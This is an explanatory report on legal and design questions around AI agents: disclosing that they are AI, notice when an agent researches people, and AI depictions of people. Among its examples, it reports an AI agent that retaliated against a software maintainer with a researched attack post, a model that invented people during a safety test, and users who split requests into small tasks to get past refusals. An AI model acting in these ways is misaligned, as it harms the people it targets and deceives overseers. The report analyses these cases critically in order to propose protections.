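A renter who uses an AI agent for personal purposes is exempt from the GDPR under its household exemption, and has no duties under the AI Act either. But the AI Act still covers personal use, because it requires the company that provides the agent to build it to disclose that it is AI.

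In early 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* found no official guidance on how the AI Act applied to agents. The European Commission provided some in July, in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines cover agents that deal with people other than the user, for example when making bookings, managing correspondence or negotiating contracts. Under the guidelines, a provider that can't predict when its agent will interact with a person should instruct the agent to identify itself as an AI whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

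One of the Commission's examples is an email with an AI label at the top. A disclosure that appears only in terms and conditions or a web address is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". By these standards, Tenner's opening line was a good disclosure, but the second agent's disclosure was poor because Schneier would have had to read the whole email to reach it.

The Commission also expects agents to disclose whom they are acting for. This would help the landlord more than the label would, but it has weaker legal support, because Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. As Conventus Law noted in comments on a draft, the Act doesn't use the word "agent", so the guidelines go further than its text. They are not binding, and a provider that objects to naming its users could ask a court to reject the Commission's interpretation.

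Several kinds of message may not need a label:

- **Messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent.** If Ana has the agent draft an email, reads it and sends it herself, the landlord is dealing with Ana. The mere possibility of human review is not enough. Approving 40 emails with one tap would be hard to call a proper review.
- **Messages that are obviously from AI.** The Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt. Few emails would qualify. In experiments by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), 4,600 participants could not reliably tell AI-written personal profiles from human ones, and models have improved since.
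- **One-way messages.** The duty concerns systems capable of a two-way exchange. An agent that sends emails but cannot read the replies might escape it, although such an agent is probably more annoying than one that can.
- **Scientific research.** The Act excludes AI systems developed and used only for research. The Commission's example is a test of whether people can tell AI speech from human speech. Something like the Zurich experiment might therefore escape the duty if the researchers built the system for that purpose, which would leave ethics committees and data protection law as the main safeguards.

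Anyone affected can complain to a national authority, and fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits. But a landlord who gets an unlabelled email may not realise there is anything to complain about, and even one who suspects AI may not know which company provides the agent. A regulator could find violations more easily by testing popular agents itself, for instance by having each one email a test landlord.

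#### American bot laws

California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law applies to communication "online", which it defines in terms of public-facing websites and applications, so it might not cover a private email. It would not have applied to most of the Zurich comments, even if their readers had been in California, because the researchers weren't selling anything or seeking votes.

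Other states require disclosure in different circumstances. In Utah, a business using generative AI in a consumer transaction generally must say so if the customer clearly asks, while members of licensed professions must disclose it unprompted in certain high-risk conversations. Maine requires businesses to tell consumers they are dealing with a chatbot if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. Maine's approach suits emails better because recipients who believe they are writing to a person have no reason to ask.

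Older marketing laws cover some of what the bot laws omit. The US CAN-SPAM Act requires commercial emails to include a postal address and a way to opt out. The EU's ePrivacy Directive prohibits marketing emails that conceal whose behalf they are sent on or that lack a valid address where recipients can ask for the emails to stop. Both laws apply whether a person or an agent writes the email.

| Rule | Disclose AI? | Disclose for whom? | Disclose why? | Give a way to stop? |
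|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Commission guidelines, not binding | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU ePrivacy Directive, marketing emails | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| US CAN-SPAM Act, commercial emails | No | Yes | Usually, that it is an advertisement | Yes |
| California bot law, sales and votes | If hiding it would deceive | No | No | No |

An iLands agent selling research to someone in the EU would therefore already have to make most of the four disclosures under two laws. The biggest legal gap is for emails that sell nothing. An agent asking a researcher about consciousness, or a landlord about damp, may have to disclose only that it is AI, and in most of the United States it may not have to disclose even that.

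#### Agency law

Riedl and Desai explain that agency law uses liability to encourage agents to name the person they work for. If a human agent with authority to make a deal names the client (the "principal"), the contract is between the client and the third party, and the agent is not bound by it. An agent who hides the client is bound by the contract, so most agents have good reason to disclose who the client is.

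A message such as "I'm an AI agent acting for a client" reveals that there is a client but not who it is. A human agent who sent that message would normally be liable along with the client. A landlord who receives it from software can't sue the software and doesn't know who the client is.

Riedl and Desai worry that a dishonest client could exploit this by having an agent negotiate a risky deal and then backing out if it went badly. They also describe a restaurant that would accept a booking from a regular customer's agent but wants to refuse bots that resell tables. An AI label doesn't distinguish between the two, so the restaurant needs the customer's name.

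Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that developers should treat agency law as a list of harms to prevent, because software doesn't respond to the threat of a lawsuit as a person does. For disclosure, this would mean building agents to name their principals by default. They suggest that courts might eventually hold developers liable for harm if they hide whom an agent works for or leave disclosure out of its training.

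### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how its Claude models should behave, prohibits Claude from denying that it is an AI when someone sincerely asks. The document's honesty standards cover everyone Claude deals with, not only users, and it lists not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf as a habit of a good professional. For example, Claude could keep a renter's maximum budget confidential while negotiating for them, but it could not invent a rival offer.

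OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, also emphasizes honesty, but the main rule against misleading people in its 2025 versions refers to the user. This made sense for a chatbot, since the user was the only other person in the conversation. It is less helpful to the landlord, who is not the user. Riedl and Desai make the same criticism of honesty training in general, because someone chatting with a model already knows what it is and whom it serves.

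A rule that an agent must not deny being an AI is weaker than a rule that it must disclose this. The weaker rule suits phone calls, where a suspicious person can ask. By email, the landlord has to become suspicious, write back and wait for an answer the agent could have put in its first line. A standing instruction to disclose that the sender is an AI in any first message to a stranger would be easy to add and would meet the Commission's expectations.

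Written rules also don't guarantee good behaviour, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 showed when it invented people during the UK AI Security Institute's test. Developers therefore need to test how their agents treat outsiders, including when honesty would make a task harder.

#### When the agent uses someone's own account

Personal agents such as OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse can create the opposite problem from the iLands emails. If an agent writes from Ana's own email account, the landlord sees Ana's name and address and can easily reply to her. Nothing in the email shows that Ana didn't write it unless the agent adds a label. The AI Agent Index found that most of the products it studied had no documented default for adding one.

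This kind of email is less troubling than an anonymous one because someone is clearly responsible for it, but it can still mislead. A landlord who receives a warm message about how much Ana loved the flat's garden may choose her over another applicant who actually visited and wrote their own message. The landlord may also rely on a promise about the rent that Ana hasn't read. A line such as "Sent by Ana's AI agent" would let the landlord know to confirm anything important with her.

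### How do people respond to disclosure?

Companies have a commercial reason not to disclose that they are using AI. In a 2019 study, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from human workers or a chatbot. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as experienced workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, its sales were about 80% lower. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curter and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic, even though it handled the calls in the same way.

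That study is old, and people are now far more used to AI. But Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found a similar penalty in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), which reports 13 experiments with participants including students, investors and clients. Participants trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI for a task, and even less when they learned of it from somebody else. A company that expects recipients to find out eventually may therefore be better off telling them itself.

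These experiments mostly concern people who used AI as a tool, whereas an agent conducts the exchange itself. The penalty could be larger for agents because the recipient may feel that nobody made an effort. It could also be smaller for routine errands. A landlord loses little if software asks whether a flat is still available.

Labels seem to do less to protect people from persuasion. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that AI had written the text, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

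A label may mainly affect whether people engage, which would help reconcile the results. Customers in the sales study could end the call as soon as they heard the word "bot", while participants in the persuasion study had agreed to read the argument and judged it on its content. This suggests that disclosure gives people a useful chance to end the contact but does little for those who continue. They still need protection from false claims and invented personal stories.

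### Reasons not to disclose

#### Privacy

Naming the person behind an agent reveals information about them to a stranger. Someone who has an agent ask several shelters about free beds may be hiding from a violent partner. People also keep their names out of ordinary deals. In the 1960s, Walt Disney's company bought thousands of acres in Florida through other firms because landowners would have raised their prices if they had known who was buying. Agency law generally allows an agent to withhold a client's name, although an agent who lies about having a client may lose the deal.

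The four disclosures reveal different amounts about the user. Saying that the agent is an AI reveals very little, so privacy is a poor reason to leave it out. The agent can often replace the user's name with a description and a working contact, such as "a private renter" and an address that forwards messages. It can also state a purpose without the reasons behind it. Ana may be asking about damp because she has asthma, but the landlord only needs to know that she is considering the flat.

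This compromise doesn't suit every stage of a deal. A landlord can answer a question about damp without knowing who asked, but should know the renter's name before signing a contract.

#### Disability

A person who cannot speak may use an AI voice on the phone, and someone with dyslexia may have AI rewrite every email. A compulsory AI label could reveal their disability or lead others to take them less seriously. It would also mislead, because these people are conducting their own conversations. The Commission's exception for messages that a person reviews and sends should cover most such written help.

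The difficult cases involve people who delegate a whole exchange because of a disability. A person with severe fatigue might have an agent handle weeks of correspondence about a benefits claim and not read every message. Officials still need to know whether they can treat a statement as the claimant's own. The agent could say that it is an AI agent authorised to act for the claimant, much as a relative or adviser might explain their role, without mentioning the fatigue.

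#### Unfair treatment

A recipient may dismiss a good message just because AI wrote it. The chatbot in the 2019 study sold as well as experienced staff when customers didn't know it was a chatbot, but sold less when they did, so some of them presumably turned down an offer they would otherwise have accepted. People who need an agent's help to write in a second language could lose flats or jobs to more fluent applicants.

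Recipients are entitled to decide whom they spend time on, even if their reasons seem irrational. Hiding that the sender is an AI to get a better response uses recipients' mistaken belief to influence them. If disclosure leads to discrimination against people who rely on agents, it would be better to prohibit that discrimination where it matters, such as in housing and public services, than to let every salesperson conceal a bot.

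#### Undercover tests

Some useful investigations fail if the subject knows about them. American housing groups, for example, have testers pose as renters to find out whether landlords discriminate by race. An agent could do this cheaply by sending pairs of similar enquiries under different names, but an AI label would warn the landlord or make both enquiries easy to ignore.

Such tests need an exception, but the Zurich experiment shows that it must come with certain conditions. A named organisation should take responsibility for the test, and someone independent should approve the deception in advance. The messages should take as little of the landlord's time as possible and avoid inventing traumatic experiences. The organisation should also decide beforehand when to tell the landlords. This could be months later if the results might support a discrimination case, but honest landlords should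 eventually be told too, because they spent time answering renters who didn't exist.

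## Should people be told that an AI agent has researched them?

An organisation that uses an AI agent's research to decide something about a person should normally tell that person. Private individuals should usually be able to look someone up without the person finding out. Revealing every search would expose some stalkers, but it would also tell violent people that a former partner had been checking on them, and software that tried to tell these searches apart would often be wrong.

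### What agents change

Most of what an agent finds about a landlord was already public. It may find a property record on one site, an old forum post on another and a photograph from a running club on a third. The landlord had some privacy mainly because hardly anyone would spend a day putting these together.

For *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had an agent profile 30 consenting academics, starting with only their names and employers. One version of the agent took about five minutes per person and found 70 facts on average, of which 92% were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all of them correct. An agent profile cost less than $3. Academics are easy targets because so much about their work is online, so an agent would probably find less about most landlords. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

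At 92% accuracy, a profile of 70 facts contains about five or six errors. A renter who reads it learns more than the human experts could have told them, but also picks up several false claims that look just like the true ones.

Agents can also work out who wrote something under a pseudonym. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) took posts by 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed anything that directly identified them. For $1 to $4 per user, an agent then identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess about nearly all the others. These users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably less careful about anonymity than most people who use a pseudonym. In a harder test, the agent correctly identified nine of 33 scientists from published interviews with some identifying details removed.

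In a survey of 60 people by Chen and colleagues, participants rated a profile combined from many sources as more invasive than the separate facts, but they disagreed about whether looking up public information invades privacy at all. A duty to report every search would therefore cover a lot of research that many people don't mind.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the popular charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. The project had reserved the task for new human contributors. The agent responded with a 1,100-word blog post attacking him. The agent had searched for his personal information online, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

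The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the operator as saying they neither ordered the attack nor read the post before it appeared. He thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post.

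About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then published an article with AI-fabricated quotations attributed to him, and later apologised. Shambaugh considers himself unusually well prepared. He recognised the author as an AI agent, had already removed his details from data brokers, and had time to publish his own account the same day. Many people would have had none of these advantages.

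Telling Shambaugh about the research would have helped him only a little. The agent published its post eight hours into a 59-hour run that also included its code request, so a notice could have given him a few hours' warning at most. The operator was barely watching, so the software would have had to send the notice automatically. Shambaugh would have benefited more from knowing who the operator was and from a chance to answer the claims before they went online.

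The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A company that saw only the searches might reasonably have assumed the agent was checking who maintained the project.

### The case for telling people

The best reason to tell people that an agent has researched them is that the research may be the first sign of stalking. Someone planning to follow or harass a person may begin by collecting the person's address, workplace and weekly routine, and an agent can do this without the person noticing anything until the stalker turns up. Phones already warn people when an unfamiliar tracking tag is moving with them. A warning about repeated searches could likewise give people time to change their routine or call the police.

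Notice would also let people correct errors, such as the landlord's mistaken court case. The 25 people whom Lermen and colleagues' agent wrongly named would presumably want to know that someone might blame them for a stranger's posts.

Notice also makes casual snooping embarrassing, and Norway provides unusually good evidence of this. Norwegian tax records have been public since the 19th century, but people had to ask for them in person until the media put them online in 2001. By 2007, 40% of adults were using the lists, mostly to look up people they knew, according to the economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia. One app ranked users' Facebook friends by income. The Local reports that pupils teased classmates about their parents' incomes and that police arrested burglars who had their victims' tax data.

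In 2014 Norway began letting people see who had looked them up in the public tax lists, and searches fell by 88%. In 2018 there were still only 1.6 million searches, about a tenth of the earlier level, according to The Local's *How much tax are people paying in Norway* (2019). The person searched for can now see the searcher's name, birth year and postcode, according to the tax authority's *Search the tax lists*.

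These figures don't show how many of the lost searches were harmful. The public had helped catch tax cheats by reporting people whose declared income looked too low, according to News in English's *Tax lists released, snooping reduced*. Perez-Truglia warns that ending anonymity can discourage legitimate searches too.

The Norwegian rule was also easy to avoid. Firms offered to run searches for 100 to 200 kroner, then about $12 to $24, so that the log would show the firm's name instead of the customer's. An AI agent could do the same for a few cents unless the log named its operator. Norway could require everyone to log in because the tax authority controls the database, but that requirement would not work for the open web.

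### Who would be exposed

Many people have good reasons to research someone secretly. A woman who has left a violent partner may want to know whether he has moved to her town. If he gets a notice, he learns that she is still worried about him and may start looking for her. The police in England and Wales recognise this danger. Under a scheme known as Clare's Law, people can ask them whether a partner has a history of violence, and the police don't tell the partner.

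When the person researched has some power over the searcher, a notice can increase it. A journalist investigating a company director may lose the story if the director hears about the investigation too early. A worker who checks whether an employer has been sued over unpaid wages may fear losing their job if the employer finds out. A patient may not want a surgeon to learn, just before an operation, that the patient has been reading about the surgeon's malpractice cases.

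Leaving the searcher's name out of the notice would not always protect them. If only one woman has a reason to check where a man lives, he can guess that she searched for him.

Even without a notice, agents may reveal more than their users realise. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studies how websites can infer an agent's instructions and its user's interests or personal traits from the pages it visits. A man with his own website might therefore learn something about an agent his former partner sent there. Developers need to protect users from such inferences whether or not the law requires notice of research.

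#### Reading anonymously

In *A Right to Read Anonymously* (1996), the American law professor Julie Cohen objected to systems that copyright owners were developing to record who read digital works. She argued that people form their opinions partly by reading and will avoid controversial or embarrassing material if someone is keeping a record, so monitoring can limit what they think before they say anything.

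American constitutional law protects speech, including some anonymous speech. Cohen thought it should protect anonymous reading too, because freedom to speak does little good if people are afraid to listen. Her view had some support from a 1965 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Asking put their interest on record, which would have deterred some of them from receiving it. Cohen even argued that readers should be allowed to disable tracking software to stay anonymous.

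A renter who has an agent read a landlord's reviews is still reading, even though software fetches the pages. Telling the landlord would be a little like a newspaper telling the people it writes about who read the article. Cohen's argument is weaker when an agent combines 50 sources into an account of where a private person goes each day, because the agent has created a new record about that person. Cohen later criticised commercial profiling on similar grounds, arguing that people need some freedom from observation to develop their own views and character. That reasoning supports privacy for the landlord as much as for the renter.

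### LinkedIn's compromise

The professional networking site LinkedIn shows members some of the people who have viewed their profiles. Members can hide their names by browsing in private mode, but those with free accounts then can't see who has viewed them. A recruiter who wants a candidate's attention has a reason to browse openly, while someone checking on a former partner gives up little by staying hidden.

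A stalker can use private mode too, so LinkedIn's list of profile viewers is better at discouraging idle curiosity than at revealing dangerous visitors. Premium members also give up little by browsing privately, because they can still see people who visited openly.

LinkedIn sells Premium members a list of who viewed their profiles over the past 365 days, but refused to give one user the list in response to an access request, according to noyb's *LinkedIn locks your GDPR rights behind a paywall* (2026). The privacy group complained to Austria's data protection authority on the user's behalf. PPC Land's *noyb files GDPR complaint over LinkedIn's paywall for profile visitor data* reports that LinkedIn had told the user it provides only the requester's own data, not other members'. LinkedIn also denies that only paying members can see who viewed them, and a spokesperson points out in Raconteur's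 *Is LinkedIn's who viewed your profile feature illegal under GDPR* that free members see some of this information.

LinkedIn's privacy argument is weak for visitors who browsed openly, since LinkedIn would show their names to anyone who paid, but it is much stronger for those who chose private mode. The makers of AI agents could copy what is good about this arrangement by having agents identify themselves when researching for a business, while letting individuals search privately.

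### Secret inquiries in existing law

Governments also have to investigate people without warning them. They have dealt with the conflict between secrecy and notice in two different ways, neither of which fits AI agents perfectly.

#### Telling people after a wiretap

American police generally need a judge's order to listen to someone's calls. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, the judge must see that the people named in the order are notified within 90 days after it ends. The notice gives the date of the order, the period it covered and whether the police intercepted anything. The judge can postpone the notice for good cause and decide whether to notify other people whose calls the police heard.

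This means that the suspect's sister may never learn that police recorded her calls. But the main target should eventually find out and be able to challenge the order. In *United States v. Chun*, a judge read an appeal court's decision as treating notice as a central, or at least useful, safeguard. The judge thought the wiretap law would be unconstitutional without notice, at least for the people named in an order.

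There is little evidence on how often people receive these notices, because the official annual wiretap statistics don't count them. In a 1970s case published by Justia, the notices went out after the deadline, and two people never received one because no judge ordered it. In 2008 Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston, counted 3,886 orders for other kinds of surveillance, mostly of phone records and similar data, that the court had sealed "until further order" between 1995 and 2007. About 99.8% were still sealed. Sealing an order is not the same as failing to notify someone, but the count suggests that courts seldom revisit sealed orders unless they have a deadline.

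Intelligence agencies have more leeway not to notify people. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-511* (1978) required notice if an agency began emergency surveillance and a judge later refused to approve it. If the government showed good cause, a court could postpone even this notice for 90 days, and then waive it if the government showed good cause again.

The main European rulings come from the European Court of Human Rights. In *Klass v Germany* (1978), the court accepted that telling people about surveillance could defeat its purpose, sometimes even long after the surveillance had ended. The court was reassured that German law required notice once that risk had passed, and that an independent commission decided when it had.

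In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in December 2015, Zakharov challenged Russia's system for intercepting mobile phone calls. He conceded that police need not warn people before or during an interception, but argued that police could often tell them afterwards. The court found that Russia had violated his right to private life. People could challenge an interception only if they could prove it had happened, and without notice they had no way to get the proof (Strasbourg Observers, 2015).

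A state can solve this problem without notifying everyone. In an earlier British case, *Kennedy v United Kingdom* (2010), the court was satisfied partly because anyone who suspected surveillance could complain to a special tribunal, which would investigate without requiring proof. A similar body for AI research could check an operator's records on behalf of someone who fears a stalker, and act on what it found without identifying every harmless searcher.

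Delayed notice suits police work because investigations end. But if a woman looks up a former partner she fears, notifying him could still endanger her months later. A judge also knows the reason for a wiretap from the start, while no one in a similar position knows why a renter looks up a landlord.

#### Never telling the customer

Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities without telling the customer, who could otherwise move the money or destroy evidence. In Britain, an employee who illegally tips off a customer can go to prison for up to two years. In the United States, the ban on telling customers does not expire when an investigation ends, so innocent people usually never learn that their bank reported them.

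Secrecy makes mistakes hard to correct. A bank may close an innocent customer's account without giving the real reason, so the customer doesn't know what to dispute. The authorities also get far more reports than they can investigate, with American financial institutions filing about 4.6 million in 2023. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the typical bank said law enforcement had followed up on about 4% of its reports.

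An AI company could report a dangerous search to the police instead of warning its target. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might refer conversations to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Reporting seems right when a user asks for a woman's address and describes plans to hurt her. It would work poorly for thousands of searches that merely look odd, because the police would receive reports about many innocent people and probably do nothing about most of the dangerous ones.

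Any general duty to notify people of research about them would need an exception for banks' checks on suspected criminals. The use of that exception would also have to be hidden, because a person who found a log entry marked "withheld" would be tipped off. People with hidden entries would need to see exactly the same page as people with none.

### Could a filter find the harmful searches?

If most searches are harmless, a company could try to warn people only about the suspicious ones. Suppose that agents carry out 1,000,000 lookups of people in a month, and that 5,000 of them are harmful. A filter catches 80% of the harmful lookups and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

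harmful lookups flagged = 5,000 × 0.80 = 4,000

harmless lookups flagged = 995,000 × 0.02 = 19,900

The filter therefore sends 23,900 notices, and about 17% of them concern a harmful search. Most are false alarms, even though the filter correctly classifies 98% of harmless searches, because harmless searches far outnumber harmful ones.

| | Notify everyone | Filter with 2% false alarms | Filter with 0.4% false alarms |
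|---|---|---|---|
| Notices sent | 1,000,000 | 23,900 | 7,980 |
| Harmful lookups revealed | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless lookups revealed | 995,000 | 19,900 | 3,980 |
| Share of notices that are warranted | 0.5% | About 17% | About 50% |

The filter is far better than notifying everyone, because it exposes 975,100 fewer harmless lookups and misses only 1,000 harmful ones. But to make even half the notices warranted, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.4%. The company also might not know how common harmful lookups are. If only 500 of the million were harmful, the original filter would send 20,390 notices, of which 2% would be warranted.

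The real errors would probably be worse than these numbers indicate, because they would not fall on people at random. A woman checking where her violent former partner lives makes many of the same searches as a man trying to find the woman who left him. She may search his name every week, look for photographs of his house and ask about his new girlfriend. So the people a notice would endanger most are among those the filter is most likely to flag.

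To tell the two apart, the filter would need information about who is searching, how they know the person, and why they want the information. It would need a record of past searches, since one search for an old address means little and 30 in a month may mean a lot. It might also need access to the user's conversations with the agent. A filter meant to protect people from surveillance would therefore require surveillance of everyone who uses an agent, and the company would end up with a list of who has been researching whom, which would be valuable to a blackmailer, a divorce lawyer or a thief.

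Shambaugh's case suggests that someone could easily avoid it. An operator can divide the work among several companies, or run an open-weight model that no company monitors. Running the filter on the user's own device would keep the searches private, but a stalker could switch it off.

### Other ways to protect people

Notifying the person searched for is often not the best response to a suspicious search. If the filter in the example refused the 19,900 harmless lookups instead of reporting them, those users would be annoyed and some would have to search by hand, but no violent former partner would learn about the search.

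#### Refusing some searches

Developers have done little of this so far. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the model Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of requests to profile someone when it had no web access and could have found little anyway. When they could search the web, it and four other models refused none. A research tool based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request, so developers can build stricter systems. But the same model refused only about 3% of requests inside the researchers' own agent, which divided the work into smaller steps.

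Someone can also split the work deliberately to defeat safeguards. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which a researcher, Li, identified anonymous scientists by giving the model a series of tasks that each looked harmless. KC and colleagues argue that privacy harms can arise this way even when every step is lawful and a reviewer would rightly find nothing wrong with any single step.

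Refusals therefore work best when they depend on the information the agent would provide, however it was found. An agent should be reluctant to give a private individual's home address together with the times they are usually out, because few honest tasks need both. Refusing to search for any private person by name would go too far, since a renter has good reason to check that a landlord owns the flat.

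#### Limiting how much an agent collects

An agent can also do less damage if it collects only what the task requires. The renter needs to know whether the landlord returns deposits, but not the names of the landlord's children. A narrow report would contain fewer errors too, because the agent would have fewer facts to get wrong.

For a database, such limits might resemble Norway's. Skatteetaten lets each person view up to 500 people's tax information a month and leaves out anyone with a secret address. The monthly limit stops people from copying the whole list but doesn't protect someone whose neighbour looks up only them. The exclusion protects people in danger, but only after they obtain a secret address. On the open web, sites could make profiling harder by removing hidden details, such as where a photograph was taken, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

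#### Letting people check

A lookup would spare people unwanted notices, but it would not necessarily protect searchers. After Norway's change, most people who logged in to the tax lists did so to see who had searched for them, according to Perez-Truglia. A jealous former partner would presumably be among the people most likely to check a similar log of AI research.

The log should therefore list organisations by name and leave out private individuals, much as borrowers can see which companies have checked their credit. A landlord could see that a relocation company and two insurers had looked them up, but not that a tenant had read old reviews before asking for repairs. Journalists would also need to be left out, even though they work for organisations. People who feared a stalker could complain to a body like the British tribunal instead of looking through the log themselves.

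#### Notice when someone uses the profile

For most research, the best time to notify someone is when an organisation is about to use the results against them. A rejected job applicant has a much greater need to know what an agent found than someone whose name it only read in passing. The applicant already knows which employer is deciding, so the notice doesn't expose an anonymous searcher. As with background checks, the employer should send the applicant the findings before it decides.

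This approach would sharply reduce the number of notices. If companies used 20,000 of the million lookups to make decisions about people, they would send 20,000 notices, slightly fewer than with the filter. They could tell which lookups required a notice without reading anyone's conversations, because a company knows when it has turned someone down. The notices would not reveal stalkers, so developers would still need to refuse dangerous requests.

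Decisions are harder to trace when information passes between companies. KC and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a chatbot's memory of a customer's cancer influences an insurance application, and the insurer has no access to the chatbot. The insurer could show the customer the answers it relied on, but could not say where the chatbot got them. The customer could find the mistake only if each organisation passed on a record of its sources.

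A renter who privately decides against a flat after researching the landlord should not have to notify the landlord, and probably doesn't have to under the GDPR's household exemption. Publishing the research is different, because damage to someone's reputation can harm them as much as a refusal. An agent that plans to publish accusations about a named private person should first send them to that person and wait for a reply, as a careful newspaper would. If the agent had done this, Shambaugh could have explained that the task was for new human contributors, and the operator would have had time to read the post before it was published.

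## Should people be told when AI is used to depict them?

Platforms should alert people who have asked for alerts when someone publishes realistic AI images or videos of them. Alerting everyone would require a face template for each person, and most victims will never have signed up for one. For sexual images, it matters more that developers refuse to make them and platforms remove them, because victims can't stop the images with a notice alone.

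### What a notice could achieve

If the renter's agent makes a joke video of the landlord and the renter shows it only to a flatmate, telling the landlord would expose a private joke and probably achieve nothing else. If the renter posts a realistic version in which the landlord admits to stealing deposits, the landlord could lose tenants and needs to know quickly.

| Depiction | What notice could achieve |
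|---|---|
| Harmless video, kept private | Very little |
| Sexual image, kept private | A chance to go to the police, but no way to be sure the image is gone |
| Sexual image, published | Removal before more people see it |
| Realistic deception, published | Removal, or a public denial |
| Obvious satire, published | A chance to complain about it |
| False text about a named person | A correction |

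Text is easier to search than pictures because it usually includes a name, but a chatbot's answer normally appears only to the person who asked. In 2025 noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children. The story was false but included correct details about his family. He found it only because he asked, and he could not tell whether anyone else had received the same answer.

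### Finding a face without a name

A picture usually doesn't come with the name of the person in it, so a platform that wants to alert that person has to recognise their face. To do this, it needs a reference picture of them, which software turns into a template, a string of numbers describing the face. The software then has to find every face in every new upload, describe each one in the same way, and report a match if the numbers are close enough to the template.

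The platform therefore needs biometric data about the person it protects, and it has to scan pictures of everyone else. Unlike Clearview AI, the operators of the three systems below asked people for consent first, though the consent Facebook obtained was open to dispute.

| | Facebook's photo alerts | YouTube's likeness detection | Sora's characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was enrolled | Users with face recognition switched on | Adults with a channel who submit an ID and a selfie video | Users who had recorded their face and voice |
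| What the software matches | Faces in new photos and videos | Faces, and more recently voices, in new videos | Nothing, because the video's maker selects the person |
| What the person learns | That they are in a photo they are allowed to see | Which videos may show an AI version of them | Every video that uses their character, including drafts |
| What they can do | Tag themselves or contact the poster | Ask for removal, or make a claim that can block the video | Delete the video or withdraw permission |
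| What became of it | Ended in 2021 | Open to all adult creators since May 2026 | Closed in April 2026 |

#### Facebook's alerts

Facebook made its face recognition templates from photos in which people were already tagged. In *Managing Your Identity on Facebook With Face Recognition Technology*, Quiñonero Candela (2017) announced that Facebook would start notifying users about photos they appeared in but weren't tagged in. Facebook also planned to alert people when someone else used their face in a profile picture, which could expose an impostor.

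Facebook sent no alert if the person wasn't in the audience for the post. This protected the poster's privacy, but a student would not be alerted if classmates shared a cruel picture of them in a group that excluded them. People could turn face recognition off, but WHYY's *Facebook expands use of facial recognition to ID users in photos* points out that Facebook would still look for other people's faces in their pictures. The setting was off by default for users who had already turned off suggested tags. Many others probably had it on without ever choosing it.

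In November 2021 Facebook shut the system down, deleted more than a billion templates and ended the alerts. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) wrote that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had the setting on, and cited growing concern about the technology and a lack of clear rules. JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021) reported that the company had recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit over its use of face recognition. The closure shows that the templates had become a liability, but we can't conclude that the alerts had failed, because Pesenti's announcement gives no figures on how often they helped anyone.

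#### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube's system looks for AI-altered versions of people who have enrolled. It began as a pilot with a few well-known creators in 2025 and opened to every creator aged 18 or over in May 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Likeness detection*. YouTube still calls the system experimental and doesn't offer it in every country. YouTube added voice matching in September, according to Macdonald (2026) in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*.

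The system searches only new videos, once each. Possible matches go into a list that the person can filter by number of views. The list may include genuine footage, and the system can miss fakes. For each match, the person can request removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright request if the video reuses their own footage, or leave it up. When deciding whether to remove a video, YouTube considers how realistic it is and whether it contains parody, satire or something else of public interest.

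Since August 2026, people have also been able to make a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) describes the grounds on which the uploader can dispute it: the person consented, the video is satire or in the public interest, it doesn't involve AI, or it doesn't show that person. Labelling the video as AI-generated is no defence, because telling viewers doesn't give the uploader permission to use another person's face.

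YouTube planned to let uploaders see who had made a likeness claim and whose face the system had detected. This could discourage someone who is afraid of the uploader from making a claim. YouTube's ordinary privacy complaint form is safer for them because it withholds the complainant's name.

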